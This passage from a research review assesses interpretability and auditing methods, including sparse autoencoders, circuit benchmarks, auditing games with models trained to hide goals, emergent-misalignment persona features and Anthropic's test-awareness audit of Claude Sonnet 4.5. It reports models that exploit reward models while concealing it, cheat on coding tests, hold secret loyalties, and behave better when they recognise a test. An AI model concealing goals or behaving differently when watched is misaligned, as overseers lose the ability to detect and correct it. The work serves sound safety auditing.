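where m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer for the other input. Suppose the full model prefers "Mary" to "John" by 4, an empty circuit gives −4, and the proposed circuit gives 3. Its faithfulness is 7 ÷ 8, or about 0.88.

To compare methods fairly, Mueller and colleagues measured the faithfulness of circuits of many sizes and scored each method by the area between the resulting curve and 1, so 0 is the best score. A method that uses gradients to estimate each connection's importance did best overall. It scored 0.03 for GPT-2 on the name task and 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B on difficult science questions, while random circuits scored 0.75 and 0.74.

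These scores show that the methods find connections that matter, but they are weaker evidence on whether small circuits suffice. The area covers circuits of every size, from 0% to 100% of the connections, so circuits with under 5% of the connections can change the score by at most 0.05, as long as faithfulness stays between 0 and 1. The team also tested the methods on a small model trained to contain a known circuit. The best method ranked a connection in the circuit above one outside it 81% of the time, so it still made many mistakes.

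The second part tests whether a model contains a particular intermediate quantity. If a model adds by carrying, it should be possible to change the carried digit alone. For example, inserting the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, while the model works on 17 + 25 should make it answer 32 instead of 42. A supervised method that looks for the best directions to exchange produced the predicted answer 35% of the time in Gemma 2 2B and 65% in Llama 3.1 8B, in the best layer of each. It did much better at locating the position of the right option in easier science questions, with 88% and 84% respectively.

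The result on carrying may be weak because these models add as Haiku does, by combining rough and exact pathways, which would leave no separate carry to find. The models may instead compute a carry that the method missed. SAE latents did no better in this part than the individual activation values, which again counts against the claim about units.

The benchmark has since led to better methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants found better circuits by combining several methods and by dropping components whose effects were unstable. Entrants also located intermediate quantities more accurately with nonlinear methods. This second improvement needs some caution, because a flexible enough method may compute the quantity itself instead of finding it in the model, much as a probe can detect dogs by combining a model's representations of snouts and fur.

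The benchmark supports the general conclusion that researchers are making progress in finding circuits and can now measure it. It does not directly test Anthropic's attribution graphs, which connect latents on one prompt, whereas most circuits in the benchmark's first part connect larger components over a whole task.

### Training models to have simple circuits

OpenAI researchers instead trained models whose circuits would be easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set most of a model's weights to zero after every training step, keeping only the largest in each matrix, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

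The researchers trained sparse models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of parts, that could reach a loss of 0.15 (a probability of about 86% for the right answer) with all other parts fixed at their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing the circuit from a sparse model badly damaged its performance, so the parts were necessary as well as sufficient.

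One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early neuron responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second signal, which determines which quote closes the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Unlike an attribution graph, it includes the attention step and has no error terms.

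Studying a second circuit led to a more impressive prediction. The circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, then comparing the average with a threshold. To use invented numbers, two opening brackets in 8 tokens give an average of 0.25, which exceeds a threshold of 0.2. In a list of 20 tokens the average falls to 0.10, so the model should wrongly close a nested list with one bracket. Gao and colleagues found that long lists did cause this mistake in the full model. The researchers could also cause the opposite mistake by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Long lists caused the first mistake in dense models of similar ability too, which suggests that those models count brackets in a similar way.

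The team chose the three circuits it studied by hand because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, was only partly readable. Even the parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them, so knowing what a part does in one task does not fully explain what it does in the model. More complex tasks still used some polysemantic nodes.

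The 16-fold figure also comes from comparing sparse and dense models with the same predictive ability, both divided into individual neurons and channels. It does not compare the sparse circuits with what a transcoder might find in the dense model. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, so developers could not simply train their best models this way.

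*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up study of the sparse models, reports that a substantial share of their remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of the weights in dense models. This strengthens the evidence that training can make a network readable. Researchers can use sparse models to learn how ordinary networks work only if the two kinds of model solve problems in the same way.

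To investigate that, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both experiments used the same small, four-layer dense model, and the team described the results as preliminary. They hope to train bridged models for narrow subjects such as deception, where even a partial explanation might be useful. They acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

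## Finding hidden goals planted in a model

When Lindsey and colleagues traced the behaviour of a model with a hidden goal, they already knew what the goal was. In an auditing game, by contrast, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. This stops the investigators from adjusting a method until it gives the expected result, and the organisers can score each attempt because they know the answer. An audit of an ordinary model can't be scored this way, because nobody knows whether auditors who find nothing have missed something. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) gives this as a reason to test auditors on models with known faults.

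Unlike the researchers in the probing and steering experiments, the investigators in auditing games don't know what to label, so these games also test what SAEs were supposed to be good at.

### A model trained to exploit its reward model

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. Their model's hidden goal was to exploit flaws in reward models. A reward model is a network that predicts how people would rate an answer, and developers train language models to earn high predicted ratings. If the reward model overrates some habit, this training can teach the language model that habit.

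Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt Marks and colleagues' model on Llama 3.3 70B in the same three stages. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a fault so they can study it. In the first stage, the model read synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as rewarding film recommendations, needless decimal places and reminders to vote. In the second, it learned to act on those biases. Marks and colleagues taught this with example answers and then reinforcement learning, while the replication used pairs of answers and trained the model to prefer the one that exploited more biases.

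The third stage trained the model to conceal its goal. An automated interrogator tried to make it confess, and training favoured answers that revealed nothing. One of the 52 biases also gave the model a reason not to confess, because the documents claimed that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit such flaws.

A model could learn all this as a list of habits without any general goal. To check, both groups left five biases out of the second stage, so the model had been trained on text about them but not trained to exploit them. The replicated model also came to exploit these, as expected if it had learned to please reward models in general. A version trained only on high-scoring answers generalised less well.

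### What three wins out of four can prove

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the original model found the hidden goal. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) says that successful teams identified it by inspecting active SAE latents. If so, an unsupervised tool led people to something they had not thought to label.

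It is less clear that the teams needed the SAE. Marks and colleagues had trained it on text that included the synthetic documents, and an SAE trained on many texts about reward-model biases is likely to contain latents for those biases. An auditor inside a company could train an SAE on the company's data in the same way, but could also search that data and read about the biases directly. Both methods rely on written descriptions of the hidden goal. To measure what the SAE adds, organisers would have to compare teams that had only data search with teams that had data search and an SAE.

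Prompting alone also revealed information about the original model's biases. Marks and colleagues found such information in 1.2% of samples when the model wrote the user's next message instead of its own, and in 11.4% when it continued a third-person description of an assistant behaving strangely. At the higher rate, 25 samples have about a 95% chance of containing at least one clue, although an investigator would still have to recognise it.

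Four teams are also too few to measure much. Three wins out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%, at the 95% confidence level. Comparisons between tools are weaker still. Even if the losing team were the only one without a particular tool, there would be a one-in-four chance of that happening by luck alone.

The replication gives a cleaner hint that SAEs can help, because it used a Goodfire SAE that was not trained on the documents. After concealment training, the two sampling methods revealed almost nothing. But one of the 20 most active latents fired wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by quoting a country's population or by recommending a film, and it also fired on the synthetic documents, so it linked habits that look unrelated. However, the researchers knew what they were looking for, and in the original Llama this latent fires mainly on technical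 and scientific text, so a team might have learned very little from its usual description. Sheshadri and colleagues were unsure whether finding it would have helped.

### Agents that can replay the game

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents to play it many times. An agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to finding the goal.

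This is better evidence for interpretability than the human game, because the agents could restart from the same point with different tools. But the training data still described the hidden goal, and Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agents, which may have inflated their scores.

Another of its agents, which only held conversations, found seven of ten behaviours planted in other models, although a person had to review the transcripts. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a later blind test in which a person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs among five models, but these saboteurs had not been trained to hide.

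### Models that keep a secret

Other researchers built smaller games in which the secret is a single fact. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) introduced "Taboo" models, which give hints about a secret word but never say it. The researchers read these models with the logit lens, which treats an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last layer and converts it into word predictions. In a model whose word was "smile", the probability of "smile" peaked around layers 30 to 37, even though the model never wrote the word.

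In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) then compared such tools with questioning. Besides Taboo models, they trained models that knew the user's gender but denied it, and models that obeyed an encoded instruction without revealing it. A small language model acting as auditor had to guess the secret from one exchange and the output of one tool.

To choose which SAE latents to show the auditor, they multiplied each latent's average activation by a factor that favours rare latents:

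score = (average activation) × ln(1/d),

where d is the share of tokens in ordinary text on which the latent fires. A latent with an average activation of 2 that fires on one token in ten scores about 4.6. One with an average of 1 that fires on one in 10,000 scores about 9.2, so the auditor sees the rarer latent first.

On ordinary prompts, the logit lens and SAEs generally helped the auditor. The same readings from the model before secret training gave little or no help, so the signal came from the secret. When the auditor asked about the secret directly, questioning the model worked better than internal tools. The most effective method was prefilling, which forces the model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret is:" and lets it continue. Prefilling and a similar method, sampling the user's next message, succeeded over 90% of the time on the gender and encoded-instruction models.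 Internal tools also beat the baseline on those models, but by less. Nothing worked well on Taboo models under direct questioning.

Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker internal results by noting that a model can refuse a question without representing the secret in its activations. This limits any tool that reads activations, however good its dictionary. The auditor also did better with lists of words than with descriptions of latents, perhaps because a secret word is easier to recognise in a list.

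Newer tools describe activations in plain language. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one such tool named the secret word at 14–27% of token positions in twelve Taboo models. Its developers trained it only on the original models, so it did not need retraining for each new secret.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

*AuditBench* made broader comparisons possible with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, made-up citations or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that showed it or on documents that described it, and then used either a weaker or a stronger kind of concealment training. Before concealment training, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the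 conversation-trained ones on about 9%, according to their post on the benchmark. The stronger concealment training cut these rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per attempt. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
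|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Those three methods without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the internal tools matched the best questioning methods, but two helped on some models: steering with a direction computed from prompts that draw out confessions, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

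The averages combine very different results across models. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by 3.5 points on document-trained models and by 3.8 points on conversation-trained models. The questioning methods' advantage also varied. Text completion succeeded over 80% of the time on document-trained models, probably because a model that learned its behaviour from documents will readily write more of them. On conversation-trained models with strong concealment, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

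### Why a good clue may not help the agent

Some tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them alone but did not help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One cause was that agents neglected tools they had. Agents given text completion without a helper model did not use it at all in two thirds of their attempts. Tools also distracted the agents. Steering models towards honesty often produced confessions to faults the models did not have, and the agents followed these false leads.

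The third cause bears most directly on SAEs. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test answers. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agents still asked generic questions about puzzles and code and failed to guess the behaviour. A readable latent can identify a topic without revealing what the model does wrong with it.

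In another case, the SAE was enough for the agent to find a hidden bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 attempts, when it could see latents for AI governance and regulation. The agent found the bias in only one of 16 attempts with ordinary chat, but in 14 with activation oracles and 15 with prefilling using a helper model.

Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and a stronger agent might make better use of the same clues. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how researchers package a tool may matter less as agents improve. But that change would also help questioning methods, so it gives no reason to expect SAEs to catch up.

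Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, avoided the problem of interpreting clues by training models to describe their own behaviour. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of models and trained one small set of extra weights that made each model report its own. With these weights added to the *AuditBench* models, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best method in the comparison and 44% with the best internal tool. The lead over questioning is uncertain, because *AuditBench* reports 58% for text completion.

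With the adapter, the replicated reward-model exploiter revealed 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two without it, but it never stated the goal behind them. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that such adapters may report many behaviours without their common cause, which a full account of the mechanism should supply.

### Separating insight from better questioning

A tool that examines a model's internals can appear to work in these games even when asking the model better questions would have revealed the same answer. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, designed a test to rule this out. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. For example, a model might break a safety policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some models learned to explain the true rule, some learned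 to explain a false one, and some learned no explanation.

An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and predicted the model's other decisions. The average accuracy was:

| What the agent saw besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
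| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE latents | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model was the best method when it explained itself truthfully. Otherwise, only gradient-based methods helped. The best of these, relevance patching, estimates how much each part of the input moved the model's answer towards yes or no. It uses the model's internals, so the result is a modest success for internal access. But it doesn't need a dictionary of readable units, and the methods that do gave no reliable improvement.

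Zhong and colleagues then measured how well each tool's output separated the facts in the rule from the irrelevant ones. The gradient methods scored an AUC above 0.79, while the SAE signals scored about 0.50, no better than chance. Many of the other tools mainly reflected which facts were in the prompt rather than which ones the model used. This is a problem for the claim about mechanism, since attribution graphs are supposed to show what the model used. However, the test used Gemma 2 2B with the Gemma Scope transcoders, and Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders for Claude may do better.

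### Whether planted behaviours are a fair substitute

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training an existing model intensively on one narrow subject. This can leave traces that show up even on unrelated text, so an internal tool may detect the training rather than the kind of fault that develops on its own. Cywiński and colleagues saw this in an early draft, for which they had trained the Taboo and gender models without unrelated conversations. Internal tools looked unrealistically effective on the Taboo models, and they corrected this by adding ten times as many unrelated examples.

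*The Model Organism Lottery* tested the objection more systematically. Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in models with about a billion weights. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The figure fell to 16.3% when the researchers passed on the quirk without the artificial training data, by training fresh models on the ordinary output of the first ones. The quirk was also often harder to find when they worked it into the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards. SAEs gave little valid signal throughout.

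Mixing in unrelated data, as Cywiński and colleagues had done, did not reliably correct the problem. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the quirk clearly harder to find in two and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four. The type of behaviour matters too. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), internal tools helped an agent find planted racial biases in clinical models, but steering made biases about age harder to find.

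The organisers of these games accept much of the criticism. Anthropic acknowledges that planted behaviours may be unrepresentative, but values them because researchers can measure what an auditor misses only if they already know the answer. Because of that risk, Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in several ways, and they advise against trusting a tool that works on only one kind of model. Zhong and colleagues add that failures are still informative, because a tool that cannot find a simple planted rule is unlikely to succeed in a real audit.

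That last argument applies well to tools in general but less well to SAEs. Researchers often use a dictionary trained on the model before they planted the behaviour, so it may lack latents for what the model has just learned. It could better represent a behaviour the model had all along. Planted behaviours may therefore be too easy to find with tools that detect traces of recent training, and unfairly hard to find with an older dictionary.

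In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. An AI investigator searched ordinary responses for surprising behaviour and edited the prompts to find its cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A second agent then had to predict, from the original exchange, whether a given edit would change the behaviour.

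Activation oracles, SAEs and tools that describe activations in plain language had all helped in games with planted behaviours, but none improved these predictions for either of the two models tested or any of the three families of predicting agent. Their output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never included a statement that one caused the other. The plain-language descriptions contained an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

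This counts against the hope that SAEs would do better on behaviours a model already had. It is weaker evidence that planted behaviours are too easy, because the task also changed. In an auditing game, a tool can help by suggesting a topic to ask about, but here the agent already knew the behaviour and the suspected cause and had to work out whether they were connected. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded steering and other interventions, because an agent that could intervene would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Lindsey and colleagues had used those methods to confirm their causal explanations of Claude.

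## What interpretability found in real models and data

Some researchers now argue that SAEs are best suited to problems where nobody knows in advance what there is to find. A company checking a model before release has this problem, as does a social scientist searching thousands of speeches for whatever separates two parties. In an auditing game, by contrast, the organisers know what they have hidden.

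Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argued in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are useful for finding concepts researchers have not specified. They noted that in the tests SAEs had lost, the concept was given at the start, as in detecting whether a text mentions basketball or making a model talk about a bridge. SAEs had done well when the task was to find the concept, such as which properties of a headline attract clicks or what Claude represents after writing the first line of a couplet. The concept can be a familiar one like surprise, which a researcher may not have guessed predicts clicks.

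They argued that a dictionary suits such questions because it can contain unexpected candidates and is still short enough to search. Errors in the latents also do less harm in this use. A latent that misses half the cases makes a bad detector, but researchers who use it only to form a hypothesis can check that hypothesis on the data without the latent.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reached a similar view in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He called SAEs "actually pretty great" at suggesting explanations nobody expected, though they performed worse than linear probes and steering vectors when his team already knew which concept to look for.

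Peng and colleagues drew this distinction after the results were in, and one of their two main positive examples was an earlier paper by the same five people. The auditing games also count against it. The agents in *AuditBench* did not know what they were looking for, and SAEs still gave them little benefit. SAEs are therefore good at discovery only if they find things that a simpler search would miss, so baselines matter as much here as they did for detection and steering.

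### Patterns in labelled text

The best-tested example of discovery comes from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025). Its method, HypotheSAEs, looks for properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as whether people click on a headline. An OpenAI model first turns each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that summarises it. Movva, Peng and colleagues train a small SAE on these embeddings and use a regression to select the latents that best predict the outcome. A language model then describes each selected latent, and they test each description as a hypothesis on texts they had set aside.

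A latent may predict the outcome well even though its description does not. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how much can be lost. For an outcome between 0 and 1, let S be the gap between its average when a property is present and its average when the property is absent. Then

|S(description) − S(latent)| ≤ (1 − m) ÷ q.

Here m is the lower of the description's precision and recall as a guide to when the latent fires, and q is the lower of the share of texts on which the latent doesn't fire and the share that lack the described property. Suppose that 70% of speeches on which a latent fires are by Republicans, compared with 50% of the rest, so S is 0.20. If the latent fires on a tenth of the speeches, the description also fits a tenth, and m is 0.9, then q is 0.9 and the limit is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11. The Republican share must then differ by at least 0.09 between speeches that fit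 the description and those that don't. If m is only 0.8, the limit rises to 0.22, and the description might not predict party at all.

Movva and colleagues tried the method on news headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. They compared it with BERTopic, which sorts texts into topics, and with two methods that rely more heavily on language models. One of these, NLParam, trains a network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe the network's units. The other, HypoGeniC, shows a language model some examples and asks it for hypotheses. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. The time and cost below are for the speeches.

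| Method | Significant hypotheses out of 60 | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 45 | 18 minutes | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 24 | 15 hours | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 23 | 3 minutes | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 20 | 10 hours | $11.02 |

The comparison was unequal in some respects. To limit costs, the team gave NLParam and HypoGeniC at most 20,000 training examples, while HypotheSAEs used all 200,000 reviews and 114,000 speeches. HypoGeniC also proposed its hypotheses with a smaller language model than the one that described the latents. But every method could use the full set of headlines, and on that dataset HypotheSAEs found 15 significant hypotheses, compared with five for NLParam, three for HypoGeniC and one for BERTopic. Peng and colleagues report that HypotheSAEs also beat a version that selected numbers directly from the embeddings without the SAE, the comparison that isolates what the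 SAE adds.

Some of the findings were new. An earlier study had used a language model to produce five hypotheses about the same headlines, and these predicted which headline was more popular with an AUC of 0.59. Adding the 15 from HypotheSAEs raised the AUC to 0.70. Individually, the hypotheses were weak predictors, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.58.

This is good evidence that SAEs are useful for discovery, and the success here is due to the SAE rather than an older tool. However, the hypotheses are about headlines and speeches, not the network that produced the embeddings. They would be just as useful if the latents had nothing to do with how that network works, so they provide little evidence for or against the claims about units and mechanism.

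Researchers have also used this approach to study the text that models write or learn from. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, treated latents as tags and compared the tags on different models' answers. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, their summary of the project, reports that Grok 4 states its assumptions more carefully than other leading models. Peng and colleagues also describe a study that used latents to examine the human ratings developers train models on, and found that raters tended to prefer toxic responses. A developer can check and act on these findings without trusting the dictionary, as with the dataset flaws that probing researchers found with SAEs.

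### Whether a model recognises a name

Language models sometimes invent facts about people they know nothing about, and sometimes decline to answer. To find out what makes the difference, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each Gemma Scope latent, they then calculated

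s = (share of unknown names on which it fires) − (share of known names on which it fires).

They calculated s separately for each of the four kinds of name and chose the latent with the highest minimum score, so that it had to work for all four. It fired on an invented player called Wilson Brown and on a song called "Turquoise Submarine". Reversing the subtraction gave a second latent, which fired on LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine".

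Pushing the chat version of Gemma 2 2B along the unknown-name direction made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Pushing it along the known-name direction had a weaker effect overall, but made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, an unknown name. The unknown-name direction works partly by reducing how much later attention heads attend to the name, which they normally do to retrieve facts about it.

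The pushes were about twice the usual size of the activation, which is enough to disrupt many behaviours. As a control, Ferrando and colleagues pushed equally hard along ten random latents. This makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the search needed an SAE. The main experiments didn't use the natural baselines, a linear probe and a difference of means, as controls. Either would have been easy to add because the researchers had already labelled the names as known or unknown.

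By Peng and colleagues' standard, this was therefore partly a known concept. The discovery was that one direction worked for athletes, films, cities and songs, and a linear probe could also have revealed this. Ferrando and colleagues cite Gottesman and Geva, who had used probes on names to predict how well a model would answer questions about them.

The finding has some independent support. Lindsey and colleagues later traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, though one of their attempts to control it failed. Still, two teams using different models and dictionaries found that recognising a name helps determine whether a model answers. This supports the claim about mechanism more than it supports the superiority of SAEs.

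### The persona behind emergent misalignment

A model trained to misbehave in one narrow way can become malicious in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. After OpenAI staff trained GPT-4o on bad car maintenance advice, it gave suggestions such as robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an SAE to investigate why this happens.

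Their method, called model diffing, compares a model before and after training. Using an SAE with 2.1 million latents, they measured how much each latent's average activation on 44 test prompts rose after the training on bad data. They steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents that rose most and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest fired on speech by morally dubious characters and on role-play jailbreaks, so they named it the "toxic persona" latent. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down made the versions trained on bad data behave better. Several of the other nine concerned sarcasm.

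This suggests why the misbehaviour spreads beyond car advice. A model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Strengthening a villainous one lowers the loss on the new training data by making bad car advice more likely, but it also makes bad advice more likely on other subjects.

The latent also gave an early warning of misalignment. When the team mixed correct and incorrect training examples, its activation rose substantially with only 5% incorrect data, whereas misbehaviour appeared on the misalignment test only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the same test but behaved more deceptively in others. The result from the cheating model is more persuasive than the latent's perfect separation of aligned from misaligned models,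 because the team had used some of those misaligned models to choose the latent.

Wang and colleagues wrote that SAEs let them make progress faster than simpler methods did, but they based this on their experience, not an experiment. They also describe concurrent work in which Soligo and colleagues used a simple method, taking the difference of means between misaligned and aligned responses, to find a direction that controls the behaviour. The direction made a normal model misaligned, and removing it from several misaligned models improved them.

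A difference of means gives a direction without a description, whereas the SAE provided both and linked them to examples from ordinary text. However, when OpenAI trained reasoning models to give bad answers, some of them produced text before answering that mentioned a "bad boy" persona. Someone who read that text and computed a difference of means could have reached much the same conclusion without the SAE. The repair did not use interpretability. Training on about 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misalignment from a model previously trained on insecure code.

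The team also knew what misbehaviour to look for, which it acknowledged made the audit relatively easy. To see how much that mattered, it repeated the first step using only the training data, without the test prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the 100 that rose most. An investigator could read 100 descriptions in an afternoon, but it is less clear whether they would have picked out the right ones without knowing the problem.

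Researchers outside OpenAI have since found similar latents. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used SAEs on four open models. Steering with single latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones close to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted the persona before training any misaligned model and compared it with random subspaces of the same size. This strengthens the case that narrow training activates something the model already contains.

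### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes the best-known use of interpretability on a model before release. As far as Anthropic knew, this was the first pre-release audit of a leading language model's internals.

The audit addressed a problem with the company's behavioural tests. In one set of 100 invented scenarios, each designed to tempt the model into misconduct such as deleting evidence, Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, while the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 did in about 11%. But Sonnet 4.5 said in over 80% of its responses that the scenario looked like a test, which makes its perfect score hard to interpret.

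Anthropic first compared an early version of the model with the final one, using an SAE trained on a version in between. On several misalignment tests, the ten latents whose activation had risen most included some for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-written text. In the invented scenarios, the team measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not explain the rise. The same comparison on ordinary documents showed little change.

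The team also had a method that needs no dictionary. It exaggerates the difference between two models' scores for each possible next token:

amplified score = new + α(new − old)

With α = 1, a word that scores 1 in the old model and 2 in the new one scores 3. Exaggerating the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 this way made the model mention tests earlier and more often. In one case, the exaggerated model mentioned a test where the normal Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned one. Together with Sonnet 4.5's own remarks, this gave Anthropic good reason to suspect test awareness even without the SAE.

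To see how much the awareness mattered, the team tried to suppress it by steering. It used the directions of ten SAE latents and four differences between pairs of prompts. One pair contrasted an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" with an AI having an ordinary conversation. The team subtracted one direction at a time at every token and repeated the tests:

| Test | Responses that mentioned a test | Misaligned before steering | Highest rate after steering |
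|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

All 14 directions reduced mentions of testing in the invented scenarios. Most produced misconduct in 5% of cases or fewer, and some produced none. In one scenario where the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files, the steered model did its routine work and then deleted them. Ten random latents produced no misconduct at the strength used for the chosen latents, so steering that strongly in just any direction is unlikely to have the same effect.

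Anthropic concluded that test awareness explained part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement. This is a weaker claim than the common summary, that the model scored 0% because it recognised the tests and that its true rate was about 8%. On research sabotage, Sonnet 4 had misbehaved over 40% of the time, far more than Sonnet 4.5 did under any steering. The 8–9% rate is also the highest result from 14 directions, so it probably somewhat overestimates the rate for that direction. Eight cases in 100 prompts are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%, so the test could not show that the steered model was safer than Sonnet 4 in these scenarios.

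Steering also does not show exactly how a model would behave if it believed a scenario was real. It may remove only some of the model's awareness that it is being tested, or it may impair the model's reasoning. Anthropic also could not rule out that some directions mixed test awareness with ethical behaviour, although neither the prompt pairs nor the texts that activated the latents mentioned ethics.

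The team therefore looked for the effect without steering. It took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, excluded those that mentioned a test, and checked whether the latents predicted which of the rest were misaligned. The latents predicted misalignment better than chance, but only weakly. This supports the view that unspoken awareness affects behaviour, though it explains little of the variation between responses.

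SAEs did not beat simple steering in this audit. In longer tests, where another model played the user, steering with either the latent for fake content or the direction from a pair of prompts contrasting fiction with reality increased several kinds of bad behaviour. Anthropic had scaled the two directions differently, so the results don't give a precise ranking. Nanda went further in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, crediting the success to the difference between one pair of prompts and calling the ambitious attempts at reverse engineering useless for it.

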